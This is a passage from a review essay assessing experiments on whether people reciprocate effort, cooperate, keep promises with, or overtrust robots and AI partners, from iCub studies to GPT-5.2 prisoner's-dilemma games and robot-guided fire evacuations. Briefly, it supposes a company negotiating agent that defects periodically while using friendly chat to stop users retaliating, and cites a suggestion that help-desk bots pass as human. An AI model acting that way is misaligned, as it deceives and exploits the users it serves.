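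*Effort and performance in a cooperative activity* (Chennells and Michael, 2018) provides better evidence that people will work harder for an industrious partner, and not just wait longer. In the study, 27 people pressed the space bar repeatedly to move a cursor and make coins appear. The cursor became harder to move as the round went on, and the players shared the earnings equally. The partner that participants believed they were helping was a computer program. After the partner had seemingly done a difficult task, participants pressed the key 848 times per round, compared with 759 after an easy one, and continued for 144 seconds instead of 126. They did not react to the coins any faster or more consistently, so there was again no clear sign of extra self-control.

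Together, these experiments make it fairly likely that a partner's visible effort leads people to persist a little longer when they believe the partner is human. The evidence for robot partners comes from one experiment with 26 people. John Michael co-authored every captcha experiment described here, so replications by other laboratories would be especially useful.

### A patient teacher and a considerate drummer

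The snake players saw iCub only on video, and Székely and colleagues expected a robot in the room to have a stronger effect. In *A Humanoid Robot's Effortful Adaptation Boosts Partners' Commitment* (2021), Vignolo, Powell and colleagues put 35 people in front of a real iCub and had each person and the robot take turns teaching each other.

The iCub robot taught the person sequences of five movements. If the person made a mistake, the robot demonstrated the sequence again. In one half of the session it slowed down for the repeat, taking 21 seconds instead of 15. In the other half it rushed through the repeat in 11 seconds, appearing impatient. Between these lessons, the person taught the robot five-letter words by drawing them in the air. The robot followed a script in which it failed to understand most of the words the first time, so the person had to draw them again.

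Vignolo and colleagues predicted that people would return the robot's patience by slowing down more for their own repeats. A preregistered test found no overall difference in speed (*p* = 0.41), but the effect depended on which version of the robot people met first. Those who met the hurried robot first kept slowing down throughout. Those who met the patient robot first stopped slowing down once it became hurried. The researchers conclude that people were sensitive to changes in the robot's commitment.

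The order effect is weaker evidence than it sounds. One group met the patient robot in the first half of the session and the other met it in the second. With this design, an effect that depends on the order is arithmetically the same as a difference between the two halves. It shows that people slowed down less for the robot as the session went on, which could easily be due to boredom. The claim about commitment depends on the two groups differing in the second half, when one had a patient robot and the other a hurried one. They differed in the predicted direction, but by less than two standard errors, which is not statistically reliable. In the first half, people slowed down for both versions of the robot.

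People did report learning more from the patient robot and having a better relationship with it, though the follow-up comparisons were not reliable. These opinions may have been accurate, since a slower demonstration is easier to learn from. To measure commitment directly, the researchers asked people how long they would wait for iCub if it were late for a concert. They report that the robot's patience had no overall effect on the answers.

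McEllin, Felber and Michael (2022) got much clearer results in *The fruits of our labour* with partners people believed were human. In their first experiment, 56 people tried to drum in time with a "blue" partner and a "green" partner in the next room, both played by the same assistant. The two drummers began with metronomes set to different speeds, so someone had to adjust. The assistant could hear the participant and adapt to her when playing one partner, but could not hear her and didn't adapt when playing the other.

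The researchers also told half of the participants that both partners could hear them, which made the unadaptive partner seem unwilling to cooperate. They told the rest that neither partner could hear them, which gave the unadaptive partner an excuse for not adapting. Participants then pressed the space bar up to 1,000 times to charge a battery on the screen, which earned points for one of the partners. As in the coin game, the task got harder as they went on.

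In a second experiment, 52 people tried to pick the same striped pattern as their partner. The adaptive partner usually picked the pattern that was easiest for the participant to recognise. Both partners were computer programs that participants took for people. The table shows the average number of key presses per battery:

| Task and belief about the partners | For the adaptive partner | For the unadaptive partner |
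|---|---|---|
| Drumming, could adapt | 256 | 203 |
| Drumming, could not adapt | 235 | 217 |
| Matching patterns, could adapt | 272 | 206 |
| Matching patterns, could not adapt | 262 | 254 |

In both experiments, the difference between partners was larger when participants believed the partners could adapt. This held after the researchers controlled for how well each pair had coordinated, so people were not responding only to good timing or matching choices. Good timing may still have mattered, because the better drummer received more presses even when participants thought neither partner could hear them.

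In the pattern-matching results, people may have withheld effort from an inconsiderate partner more than they rewarded a considerate one. Believing that the partners could adapt was associated with 48 fewer presses for the unadaptive partner but only 10 more for the adaptive one. These comparisons are between different groups of people, so they are only suggestive, and the drumming results do not show the same imbalance.

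If the same applies to machines, people would help a robot more if it seemed to choose to adapt than if it adapted automatically. A designer could encourage that impression by having the robot say something like "I'll slow down for you". But people who believe a machine has no choice might also excuse its failures, as the drummers did when their partner supposedly couldn't hear. Neither experiment tested partners that people knew were machines.

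### Catching effort from a neighbour

Some psychologists have claimed that mental effort is contagious, so that people concentrate harder when someone beside them is concentrating. Desender and colleagues had 38 people do a version of the joint Simon task in pairs, sitting side by side. One person had either an easy block, in which 90% of the shapes appeared on the same side as her responding hand, or a difficult one, in which only 10% did. The other always had an even mix. A screen kept them from seeing each other's shapes. When the first person had the difficult block, shapes on the opposite side from her neighbour's responding hand slowed the neighbour less, as though she were concentrating harder too.

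*Is Mental Effort Exertion Contagious?* (Mazza, Voorrips and colleagues, 2025) repeated the experiment with 176 people, then ran a more demanding version with 120. In both, the people whose blocks changed in difficulty adjusted their effort as expected, but their neighbours did not. The researchers also found a flaw in the original design. When the two people swapped roles, the second always started at the difficulty level the first had just finished, so effort may have carried over from one block to the next. When the researchers reanalysed the original data with a more robust statistical model, the effect disappeared.

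This failure does not refute the snake-game findings. The neighbours in Mazza's experiments had no common goal, did not rely on each other, and could detect effort only through subtle cues such as posture. The snake players, however, knew what their partner had supposedly done for their shared game. If they persisted because they felt they owed the partner something, effort did not have to spread from one to the other. Mazza's experiments also measured concentration, while the snake-game studies measured persistence.

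The replication makes it less likely that a robot could get people to work harder just by looking strained, whatever they believed about it. It also shows how unreliable small experiments can be, and the iCub experiment had 12 fewer participants than the original study.

### Progress messages and visible "thinking"

Many chatbots now show signs of work before they answer, such as a list of the sources they are searching or a summary of their "thinking". These signs might make users feel that they owe the software something, but this is conjecture, because none of the experiments described here tested it with a chatbot.

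The closest test is somewhat reassuring. The captcha animation in the snake game was a progress display, and when Székely and Michael told people that it came from an algorithm, the longer version kept them playing for only one more second. Their data are hard to reconcile with an increase of more than about 7%. But a chatbot, unlike that algorithm, converses fluently and calls itself "I", so people may respond to it more as the snake players responded to iCub.

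In *Watching AI Think* (2026), people who used chatbots with visible thinking commonly described the thinking time as a kind of effort. Some who used an emotionally supportive chatbot felt that it was pausing to think about them and understand what they needed. Those who used a chatbot that offered expertise described a more mechanical process of working to produce a good suggestion, and reported more trust in its advice. These findings describe how people felt, and trusting a chatbot's advice is different from feeling bound to the chatbot.

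People value a service more when they can see the work behind it, an older finding known as the labor illusion. *Worth the Wait?* (2026) applies this to AI answers that appear gradually. The length of the wait affected whether users asked another question, but not which answers they preferred. The paper points out that gradual text may suggest effort or may just be easier to read. Telling users that software sets the pace should weaken the effect if the reason is apparent effort, but make no difference if it is ease of reading.

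A chatbot's visible work can be a good reason to trust its answer, but it is a much poorer reason to feel committed to the interaction. A model that spends longer on a difficult problem may well do better, although a delay can also come from a busy server. Székely and Michael argue that a partner's effort matters because it suggests that she values the activity and would be disappointed if you left. A long calculation does not show that a chatbot would mind if the user left.

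Even if displays of effort do work, they added very little time in the snake game. An extra 9.5 seconds per round comes to about a minute and a half over ten rounds with hard captchas. The same 12% increase would add less than four minutes to a half-hour session. The extra time could be welcome with an exercise coach, and *When motivation can be more than a message* (2025) proposes fitness agents that users see as trying hard. In an app that profits from attention, the extra minutes could add up over months of daily use.

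Researchers could test this by giving all participants the same chatbot answer after the same delay. While waiting, half would see messages about how hard the chatbot was working, and half would see a plain loading symbol. The chatbot would then ask each person to help improve it by rating a long series of its answers, without pay and with the option to stop at any time. If the first group rated more answers, even though everyone knew the chatbot was software, that would be evidence that a display of effort can lead people to do more work for a machine.

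## Cooperation games and promises with a machine partner

The people who thought they were playing snake with iCub had not promised it anything, and they gave up only time by continuing. In economic games, each choice earns or costs money, and players can sometimes tell each other what they intend to do. If people feel bound to machines that cooperate with them, they should be willing to give up some money for a machine's sake, and perhaps more after making it a promise.

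### Computers as social actors

In the 1990s, Clifford Nass and colleagues at Stanford University argued that people automatically apply social rules to computers, even when they know that computers have no feelings. This is called the "computers are social actors" (CASA) theory. Heyselaar (2023) explains its reasoning in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*. For most of human history, only living creatures behaved socially, so the brain evolved fast reactions to social behaviour and didn't need separate ones for machines. On this view, people should respond socially to computers no matter how familiar the computers are.

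Fogg and Nass (1997), in *How Users Reciprocate to Computers*, tested whether people apply to computers the rule that they should help those who help them. They had 76 people use a computer that appeared to search the web for information they needed. Half got very useful results and half got mediocre ones. A computer then asked them to make as many or as few colour comparisons on its screen as they liked, so that it could build a palette that matched human perception. Half did this on the computer they had used for the search, and half on an identical one.

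People who had received useful results from a computer made 11.0 comparisons on average for that computer and 5.9 for the other one. They also worked longer for it (104 seconds against 60) and made fewer mistakes. A good mood would have carried over to the other computer, so they seem to have done the extra work for a particular machine. After mediocre results, people made more mistakes for the same computer than for the other one, which Fogg and Nass interpret as retaliation. They also point out that a designer might be able to use reciprocity without making the system do anything extra, by presenting its ordinary work as a favour.

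The effect is hard to believe as printed. With 19 people in each group, the test statistic of 14.6 for the number of comparisons would mean the two averages differ by nearly five standard deviations. If the paper printed squared values by mistake, the difference would be about 1.2 standard deviations, which is still very large.

Gerritsen, Gagnon and colleagues (2012), in *I'd Like to Introduce You to My Desktop*, tried and failed to replicate the result. Their participants imagined they had survived a plane crash in the desert and ranked seven salvaged items by usefulness. The computer then offered information that was either relevant (a flashlight makes a good signal at night) or irrelevant (early flashlights sold badly). Afterwards it asked for help ranking colours by brightness. Among the 54 people analysed, those with the helpful computer did not reliably complete more rankings than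 those with the unhelpful one.

This is only weak evidence against reciprocity. The number of rankings varied so much from person to person that the experiment had little more than a one-in-three chance of detecting a gap as large as Fogg and Nass's. The experiment also had no second computer for comparison. The researchers excluded seven people for completing a very large number of rankings, although these may have been the people who felt most obliged to help.

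Heyselaar's replication of a related experiment is more convincing. In the original 1994 experiment, a computer taught people facts about American culture, tested them and praised its own teaching. Participants then rated the computer, either on the same machine or on an identical one in another room. Those who used the same machine gave higher ratings (5.6 against 4.5), as though they were being polite to it. But each group had only ten people. Heyselaar repeated the experiment with 132 people, and both groups gave an average rating of 5.7.

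Heyselaar suggests that a computer with any social behaviour was a novelty in 1994 and no longer is. Another possibility is that the original result was a fluke, always a risk with groups of ten, and nobody can now test more people from 1994. Either explanation counts against the idea that the response is automatic and that experience cannot change it. A third possibility, which Heyselaar acknowledges, is that people now assume all computers share their data, and so were polite on both computers.

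A field experiment on the discussion site Reddit used a machine that addressed people personally, which neither replication did. Oda, Makovi and colleagues (2026), in *A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots*, gave people symbolic awards, worth $1 each, for their posts and comments. Some awards came from an account that looked human and others from one that introduced itself as a bot. Each of the nine groups, one of which received no award, had about 270 people.

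Recipients were more likely to write back to the human account than to the bot, typically to thank it. This suggests they felt less need to thank a bot, though they may also have assumed that nobody would read the message. Neither account's awards made people post more over the next 12 hours. People who learned that a bot had picked them by lottery posted less than those who received nothing, but this may be due to chance, since the researchers made many comparisons without correcting for them.

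### The machine penalty

Much research on cooperation uses a game called the prisoner's dilemma. In *Playing Against the Machine*, Anwar and Georgalos (2026) use a version in which two players simultaneously choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets 30 points if both cooperate and 17 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 37 and the other gets nothing. In a single round, a player earns more by defecting whatever the partner does, but both players earn less if they both defect than if they both cooperate.

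In many experiments, people cooperate less with machines than with each other, a gap researchers call the machine penalty. This suggests that people don't automatically return a machine's cooperation. Anwar and Georgalos describe a 2021 study by Karpus and colleagues in which people played cooperation games once, without talking. Participants expected an AI to be as cooperative as a person, but they cooperated with it less and felt less guilty about exploiting it.

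So people defected to take advantage of a partner they expected to be kind, not because they expected the machine to defect. Their lack of guilt also fits the suggestion, from research on the sense of commitment, that people keep going with a joint activity partly to avoid disappointing someone, since they may not think a machine can be disappointed.

*Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* (2025) reports that people exploit cooperative machines in some cultures but not in others. This exploitation therefore seems to depend at least partly on what people have learned to think about machines.

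Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues (2019), in *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation*, separated the effect of a machine's behaviour from the effect of people's beliefs about it. People played a repeated prisoner's dilemma with either a person or a bot, and the researchers told them either the truth or a lie about which it was (design described in Yasseri, Cui and Mutzner, 2026, *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines*). The bots were better than people at getting their partners to cooperate, but they lost this advantage when the partners knew they were playing with a bot.

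Disclosure therefore weakens the response, as it did in some of the key-pressing experiments. But here it reduced cooperation with a bot that was a good partner, even though both players earn more when they cooperate. The label made people more guarded but gave them no information about how this bot would behave. *Human-Machine Interactions*, the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's press release about the study, suggests that help desks run by bots might work faster if the bots could pass as human. The same deception would also help a bot that did not deserve cooperation.

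A broader comparison suggests that people are not equally cold to machines in every respect. Zhou, Corbett and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions*, combined 146 studies of how people respond to human partners and to machines that perform equally well. Negative numbers in the table mean a weaker response to machines:

| Response | Difference (Hedges' *g*) | Studies |
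|---|---|---|
| Prosocial behaviour, such as sharing money | −0.65 | 9 |
| Moral engagement, such as feeling guilty | −0.38 | 8 |
| Strategic choices in economic games | −0.09 | 13 |
| Trusting behaviour | −0.02 | 18 |
| Social alignment, such as synchrony or taking advice | 0.00 | 22 |

Only the differences in prosocial behaviour and moral engagement are statistically reliable. The difference in generosity was −0.65 standard deviations, which means the average person with a machine partner was less generous than about 74% of people with a human partner.

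The measures of prosocial behaviour include dictator games, in which one player decides how much money to give away and the other has no say. In strategic games, each player's earnings depend on what the other does, so someone may cooperate just to earn more. People seem to cooperate in strategic games about as readily with a machine as with a person, but they are much less willing to give a machine money when they get nothing in return. Zhou and colleagues conclude that people value machines only as a means to an end.

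The prosocial estimate rests on only nine studies, and none of the studies in the analysis appeared after 2024, so few can have used chatbots as fluent as today's. The social alignment result fits the earlier evidence that people sometimes co-represent machines or synchronize with them, but it is hard to interpret because it averages synchrony with very different measures, such as how close people stand to their partner.

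### One machine in a group of four

Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut (2026), in *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation*, tested for a machine penalty in groups and found none. Each group had three people and one bot, which the researchers described to the others as either a human or an AI. In each of ten rounds, every player received 100 tokens and chose how many to put into a shared account. The researchers multiplied the total by 1.5 and divided it equally among the four players. A player who put in one token therefore got back only 0.375 of a token, although the group gained half a token.

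The 236 participants contributed about 40 to 50 tokens at first and 30 to 40 by the end, regardless of how the fourth player was labelled. On average, people contributed 0.4 tokens less when that player was labelled an AI, and Mutzner and colleagues could rule out a difference of more than 5 tokens. The label also did not reliably affect how people played a single game of prisoner's dilemma afterwards. But in a survey, people in the AI groups reported slightly less pressure to do what the group expected and saw the AI more as a tool than as a teammate.

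Players saw only the group's total contribution, not the bot's share. Some bots always contributed everything, some contributed nothing, and some matched the group's previous average, but these differences had no reliable effect on what people contributed. It is therefore not surprising that people did not react to the bot's label either. Anyone who held back tokens to exploit the AI would also have been taking from two people.

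The 5-token limit may also be a little optimistic, because the analysis treated group members as independent even though they were responding to each other. Treating them this way tends to make estimates look more precise than they are.

The result probably applies to large shared projects in which nobody can tell who did what. It is weaker evidence about a person dealing with one machine, or with several. Mutzner and colleagues contrast it with a 2025 study by Makovi and colleagues, which found a machine penalty among people who believed that all their partners were machines. Letting players punish each other increased cooperation but did not remove the penalty, which disappeared only when they could also reward each other.

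### Talking to GPT-5.2 before playing

The machine penalty is clearest when players cannot talk. To see whether conversation would remove it, Anwar and Georgalos had 234 people play seven games of the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each game had an 80% chance of continuing after each round. People knew whether their partner was another participant or GPT-5.2, a language model made by OpenAI. They earned 8 pence a point in one game chosen at random.

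| Partner and chat | Participants | Rounds in which they cooperated | Laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, no chat | 54 | 49% | Birmingham |
| AI, one chat before each game | 72 | 84% | Lancaster |
| AI, chat before every round | 54 | 85% | Lancaster |
| Human, chat before every round | 54 | 76% | Birmingham |

A single conversation of up to three minutes raised cooperation from 49% to 84%, and talking before every round raised it almost no further. A machine can increase cooperation without being a fluent talker. In a 2018 study by Crandall and colleagues, which Anwar and Georgalos cite, a machine's pre-programmed remarks roughly doubled mutual cooperation.

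With chat, people cooperated at least as much with the AI as with a person. The 8-point difference in the AI's favour was not quite statistically significant (*p* = 0.051), and it shrank to 3 points in the last three games.

Differences in location and chat time weaken these comparisons. The Lancaster laboratory ran out of volunteers, so everyone who chatted with the AI was in Lancaster and everyone else was in Birmingham. Anwar and Georgalos consider the two groups of students comparable, and the choice of university is unlikely to explain a gap of 35 points, though it could more easily explain one of 8. People also had 120 seconds to chat with the AI before each round, to allow for its slower replies, but only 40 seconds with a human partner.

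It is also unclear whether chat removed a machine penalty or there was none to begin with, because no human pairs played without chat. Anwar and Georgalos take the frequent defection in the group without chat as a sign of a penalty. But in the earlier experiment on which they based their design, human pairs without chat cooperated in only 26% of rounds, well below the 49% here. The earlier game made cooperation harder by misreporting one action in ten, so the comparison does not settle whether there was a penalty.

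GPT-5.2 cooperated in the first round of about 90% of games or more, depending on the condition. When cooperation broke down, the human had defected first in at least 81% of cases, and in nearly all cases when there was no chat. Anwar and Georgalos suggest that extra conversations helped so little because cooperation seldom needed repair.

They also estimated which strategies people were following. A tit-for-tat player starts by cooperating and then copies the partner's last move. A grim-trigger player cooperates until the partner defects once, then defects from then on. They looked for the mix of strategies that made people's choices most likely, allowing for occasional mistakes. With chat before every round, an estimated 40% of people cooperated unconditionally when the partner was the AI, but only 15% did when the partner was human. An estimated 40% of people with a human partner played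 tit-for-tat, compared with none of those with the AI.

If these estimates are right, people left themselves more open to exploitation by the AI than by a person. But the difference in unconditional cooperation is not quite statistically reliable (*p* = 0.062), and its plausible range is about zero to 52 points. The strategies are also hard to tell apart, because unconditional cooperators, tit-for-tat players and grim-trigger players all behave identically until someone defects, and only 16% of rounds with this AI came after a defection. Some of the supposed unconditional cooperators might have retaliated at once if the AI had defected.

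### What cooperation was worth

People may have cooperated because talking to the AI made them feel like partners. They may also have cooperated for the money, since cooperating usually earned more in this game.

Suppose a player faces a grim-trigger partner. She is sure to play the first round, has a 0.8 chance of playing the second, a 0.8² chance of playing the third, and so on. If she always cooperates, her expected total is

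30 + 0.8 × 30 + 0.8² × 30 + … = 30 / (1 − 0.8) = 150 points.

If she always defects, she gets 37 points once and 17 in each later round:

37 + 0.8 × 17 + 0.8² × 17 + … = 37 + 68 = 105 points.

Cooperation is worth 45 points more, or £3.60 if the game counts for payment. Defection would be the better choice only if the game were likely to end soon. If δ is the probability of another round, cooperation pays as long as

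30 / (1 − δ) ≥ 37 + 17δ / (1 − δ),

which simplifies to δ ≥ 7/20, or 0.35. The actual probability of 0.8 was far higher.

GPT-5.2's choices fitted tit-for-tat better than grim trigger, so it was more forgiving than grim trigger implies. Even so, a player who defected once and then went back to cooperating would get 37 points, then nothing, then 30 in each remaining round. The total is 133 points, still less than 150.

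She does not have to be very confident in her partner, either. Suppose she thinks it plays grim trigger with probability *p* and otherwise always defects. If she starts by cooperating and stops when it defects, she can expect 150*p* + 68(1 − *p*) points. If she always defects, she can expect 105*p* + 85(1 − *p*). Cooperating is better once *p* is above 17/62, or about 27%.

A short conversation could easily push someone over that threshold. In the chats before each game, 98% of GPT-5.2's contributions included a commitment and 96% included a threat to punish defection. Together, a promise to cooperate and a threat to retaliate make cooperation profitable for the participant. If the AI had promised to cooperate whatever participants did, constant defection would have been worth 185 points. People without chat had to learn by playing that cooperation was profitable, and some apparently did,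 as mutual cooperation rose from 34% of rounds in their first three games to 52% in their last three.

People's messages to the AI also sound fairly calculating. In chats before every round, 14% of their contributions with the AI included reasoning about payoffs, compared with 6% with a human. They also mentioned credibility more often (12% against 2%). Anwar and Georgalos caution that people may just have been responding to the AI's long, strategic messages, whereas messages between humans had a median length of two words.

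However, self-interest may not explain everything. Anwar and Georgalos cite a 2025 study by Niszczota and colleagues, in which communication also increased cooperation with language models in games that people played only once. Defecting always pays more in such a game, so anyone who cooperates gives up money. To separate self-interest from a sense of commitment, researchers could let people play and chat with the AI for a while, then announce that the next round is the last. People who had cooperated for profit should defect, while those who felt bound to the AI might not.

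Unconditional cooperation did people little harm here because GPT-5.2 rarely defected first. It could hurt them more with a different machine. Suppose a company's negotiating agent defects in every fifth round and the user never retaliates. She will average 24 points a round instead of 30, while the agent averages 31.4. If she played tit-for-tat, the agent would average only 25.4 and would do better to cooperate. The company would therefore benefit from a friendly chat that persuaded users not to retaliate.

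### Kept promises and empty threats

Anwar and Georgalos report that speakers kept 94% to 98% of their promises to cooperate but carried out only about half of their threats to punish. They see this as evidence that people feel bound by a promise even when they make it to a machine.

These percentages combine threats and promises from people and the AI, but the AI made nearly all of them. When they chatted before every round, GPT-5.2 made a threat in 64% of its contributions and people did so in 1.6% of theirs, or about 544 threats against 14. GPT-5.2 also made about 510 promises to cooperate if its partner did, while people made about 10. The result therefore mainly describes GPT-5.2, which kept its promises and often left defections unpunished. It may sometimes have held back because the person agreed, in the chat before the next round, to cooperate again.

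There is much less evidence about people's own promises. In the chats before every round, participants stated a rule for their own play only 26 times, and they followed it 22 times. They made simple commitments, such as saying what they would choose next, much more often, in 27% of their contributions with the AI and 45% with a human partner. But the figures on whether speakers kept these commitments again combine those people made to the AI with those the AI made to them.

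The human pairs provide a clearer test of whether promises increase cooperation, because every promise came from a person. People cooperated 85% of the time after messages that contained a commitment and 78% of the time after messages that did not, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The experiment therefore does not clearly show that promising made people more cooperative, even with other humans. Researchers could test this with an AI by having it ask a randomly chosen half of participants for a promise and give the other half the same information without asking. Comparing how often the two groups cooperate would show whether people feel bound by such a promise, but not whether they are obliged to keep it.

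### A robot that gives its word

Cominelli, Feri and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and trust in human–robot interaction*, examined promises from a machine to a person. They had 162 students at the University of Pisa play a trust game. If a student stayed out, both players got €5. If she went in, her partner could either take €14 and leave her with nothing, or take €10 and roll a die that gave her a five-in-six chance of €12. A roll was worth €10 to her on average, so she could expect to gain by going in if she thought the partner was more than 50% likely to roll.

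The partner was a very lifelike robot woman called FACE, a box that lit up and spoke, or an actress. The actress wore the robot's hair and clothes and kept her face still. Before the student decided, the partner spoke one of eight sentences. Four of them promised to roll the die, and the others contained no promise, such as a simple "Good luck!" The table shows how many students went in:

| Partner | After no promise | After a promise |
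|---|---|---|
| Robot | 76% | 84% |
| Actress | 54% | 68% |
| Talking box | 74% | 79% |

None of these increases was statistically reliable. Overall, students trusted the robot (80%) and the box (77%) more than the actress (60%), perhaps because a blank-faced woman dressed as a robot is unsettling. Wristband sensors recorded more physical arousal with the robot than with the box, yet students trusted the two about equally, so a bodily reaction to a machine does not necessarily affect what people do with their money.

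Cominelli and colleagues nevertheless conclude that a robot's promise increases trust among people who see the robot as very similar to a human. Among those who rated it highly for human-likeness, 11 of the 13 who received no promise went in, as did all 10 who received one. The difference is only two people, and if promises had no effect, there would still be a 31% chance that both would be in the group without a promise. Students also rated the robot's human-likeness after the game, so some may have rated it more highly because they had decided to trust it.

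Even if the robot's promise increased trust, it probably shouldn't have. The researchers chose what the robot said, while software that simulated its mood decided whether it would roll, so the students had no particular reason to think the robot was more likely to roll if it had promised to. GPT-5.2's promises deserved more weight because it usually acted on them. In both cases, the value of the promise depended on how closely the machine's makers had tied its words to its actions, which is hard for a user to judge from one conversation.

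People may already treat machine-made promises with some caution. In a 2023 study by Bogliacino and colleagues, which Anwar and Georgalos cite, AI-generated promises were more frequent than human ones, but people believed each promise less, and overall trust was about the same.

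## Following a robot in a fire evacuation

The students who played a trust game with the robot FACE had only one sentence from it to judge it by. People in a better-known experiment had more evidence about a robot. In *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios*, Robinette, Li and colleagues (2016) had a robot guide 26 people to a meeting room, which it did badly for half of them. They then staged a fire to see whether people would follow the robot out, and all 26 followed it.

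The fact that people followed the robot is often taken as proof that people trust robots too much. It is less clear whether they followed it because they had acted together with it or for the same reasons people rely on any machine.

### The robot and the back exit

Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016) describes an experiment in which a robot led each of 26 volunteers, mostly students, to a conference room to fill in a survey and read a magazine article. The robot was brightly coloured, with the words "Emergency Guide Robot" on its side, and a hidden researcher controlled it. It led 13 of the volunteers straight to the room. For the other 13, it went into the wrong room and circled twice before it found the right one.

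While the volunteer was in the conference room with the door closed, the researchers filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. When the volunteer opened the door, they saw the smoke and the robot, which was now lit with red LEDs and pointing its white arms towards an exit at the back of the building. The volunteer could also leave through the doorway they had come in by, which had exit signs.

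Since everyone followed the robot, the experiment could not detect any effect of its earlier mistakes. Some of the 13 people who saw them may have trusted it less but still enough to follow. With such a small group, the true rate of following could also plausibly be as low as 75%, since at that rate there would still be about a 2% chance that all 13 would follow.

Whether following the robot was a mistake is also debatable. The back exit was real, and there was smoke in the hallway people had entered through. A robot that gets lost on the way to a meeting room might still know where the exits are. If a volunteer thought the robot had a 70% chance of being right and she had a 60% chance of getting out through the smoke, she should have followed it.

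The follow-up tests are stronger evidence of overtrust. In one, the robot stopped moving on the way to the conference room and an experimenter told several people it had broken down, but they still followed it in the emergency. In another, the robot pointed to a dark room blocked by furniture, with no visible exit, and most people still did not leave by the way they had come in. *Exploring Human-Robot Trust during Emergency Evacuations*, a set of slides by Wagner, one of the researchers, lists six people in a condition called "incorrect guidance". This is presumably the same test, so "most" could mean only four or five. Some of them may have stood next to the robot and waited instead of entering the dark room. But some did follow its directions, and it is hard to see what could have justified that.

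### Later evacuations

*Characterizing Evacuee Behavior during a Robot-Guided Evacuation* (Nayyar, Paik and colleagues, 2023) reports a larger physical experiment with 112 people. A smoke alarm went off without warning, and a robot offered to lead people to a distant, less familiar exit. About 95% followed it. *Learning Evacuee Models from Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation Experiments* (Nayyar, Paik and colleagues, 2023) describes what appears to be one condition of this experiment, in which 12 of 14 people followed a single robot that accompanied them. Nayyar, Paik and colleagues mention no earlier mistakes by the robot, so the experiment supports the finding that people follow robots in an evacuation, but not that they do so after seeing the robot fail.

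*Validation and Evacuee Modeling of Virtual Robot-guided Emergency Evacuation Experiments*, a preregistered replication in virtual reality, reports that people's choice of exit and trust in the robot closely matched those in a physical building. But independent evidence is scarce. Alan Wagner worked on the 2016 experiment and both of the 2023 papers. In *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research* (2021), he wrote that he knew of only one other group that had tested a physical robot in an evacuation with human subjects. That robot influenced about 12% of the evacuees to follow it.

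People also follow much less readily in some simulations. Nayyar and Wagner (2020), in *Effective Robot Evacuation Strategies in Emergencies*, had 480 people steer through an office on their own computers, with 40 seconds to escape. Some had a robot that led them towards the exit, while others saw a series of stationary robots that each pointed to the next. In half of the conditions, the robot had earlier taken them on a figure-eight detour, and in half, a crowd ran the other way. The table shows how many people followed the robot:

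| What people saw | One robot led the way | Several robots pointed the way |
|---|---|---|
| No mistake, no crowd | 75% | 27% |
| Earlier mistake, no crowd | 60% | 19% |
| No mistake, crowd going the other way | 45% | 2% |
| Earlier mistake, crowd going the other way | 12% | 3% |

With about 60 people in each condition, the drop from 75% to 60% after a mistake could be due to chance, but the drop from 45% to 12% could not. A robot's record seems to matter more when people have someone else to follow. The volunteers at Georgia Tech had no crowd to follow, which may be one reason they forgave the robot so much. Another is that people may not see a detour as a serious failure. In Nayyar and Wagner's pilot studies, 36% of people did not rate the robot that made the detour as a bad guide.

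### Books in the bin

People also comply with robots when there is no emergency. Bainbridge and colleagues had a robot ask people to do odd things, such as throw books in the bin. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports that people were more likely to comply when the robot was in the room than when it was on a screen.

The request is the same in both cases, so the robot's presence must have made the difference. Presence could make a robot feel more like a partner, but it could also make the robot's gestures easier to understand or a refusal more awkward. Throwing away a book at a robot's request also doesn't require much trust in the robot, since someone might reasonably assume that the researchers owned the books and did not mind losing them.

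The number of people who follow a robot is a poor measure of how much they trust it. *Overtrusting robots*, by Aroyo, de Bruyne and colleagues, describes an experiment by Salem and colleagues in which a robot behaved erratically and then made unusual requests, some of which involved damaging property or revealing information. People considered the erratic robot less reliable and less trustworthy, but they still carried out most of the requests, and its faults did not affect their willingness to do so.

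### Why people might have followed

The volunteers had already followed the robot through the building. A joint-action explanation is that they kept to the same roles during the evacuation. Walking with the robot might also have made them more compliant, as walking in step with an experimenter seemed to do in Wiltermuth's bug experiment.

The best hint of this comes from Nayyar and Wagner's simulation, where people were far more likely to follow a robot that accompanied them than robots that only pointed. The accompanying robot stopped or came closer if they fell behind, much as a human partner would. But it was also easier to follow, because people who met the pointing robots had to spot the next one down the corridor. The accompanying robot showed no advantage in the physical experiment, where 12 of 14 people followed it, a rate slightly below the average for all conditions.

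The Georgia Tech researchers instead thought it more likely that the robot became an authority figure under the pressure of the emergency. Wagner later recommended designing evacuation robots to act as authority figures, with beacon lights and forceful gestures, because people often ignore fire alarms. *The Development of Overtrust* suggests that people in danger may also be glad to hand over responsibility for the decision.

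People may also have believed that emergency equipment works. The robot was labelled with its purpose, and the researchers thought volunteers believed in that purpose even after watching the robot make mistakes. Someone who had seen a lift stop at the wrong floor would probably still trust the sprinklers, and might likewise think that a robot's skill at finding meeting rooms had little to do with its emergency programming. A simpler explanation, from Wagner's slides, is that few volunteers noticed the exit sign because they were focused on the robot, so they may never have chosen the robot over the sign.

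The laboratory setting may also explain why people followed the robot. The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* reports that the researchers had told volunteers they were testing the robot's ability to guide people to a room. It lists several explanations from the 2016 paper, including that people knew they were in no real danger, wanted to be polite, or thought they had to follow the robot to complete the experiment. These explanations are more likely because the volunteers gave the emergency low scores for realism.

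In a field experiment by Booth and colleagues, summarised on Wagner's slides, students who did not know they were being studied were asked by a robot to let it through a secure door. When the robot had an excuse for being there, 80% opened the door. Of the 15 students who said in interviews afterwards that they had considered it might be carrying a bomb, 13 had let it in. So people comply with robots outside the laboratory too. But these students had not done anything together with the robot beforehand, which suggests that people will do what a machine asks even without a history of joint action.

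### Ordinary over-reliance

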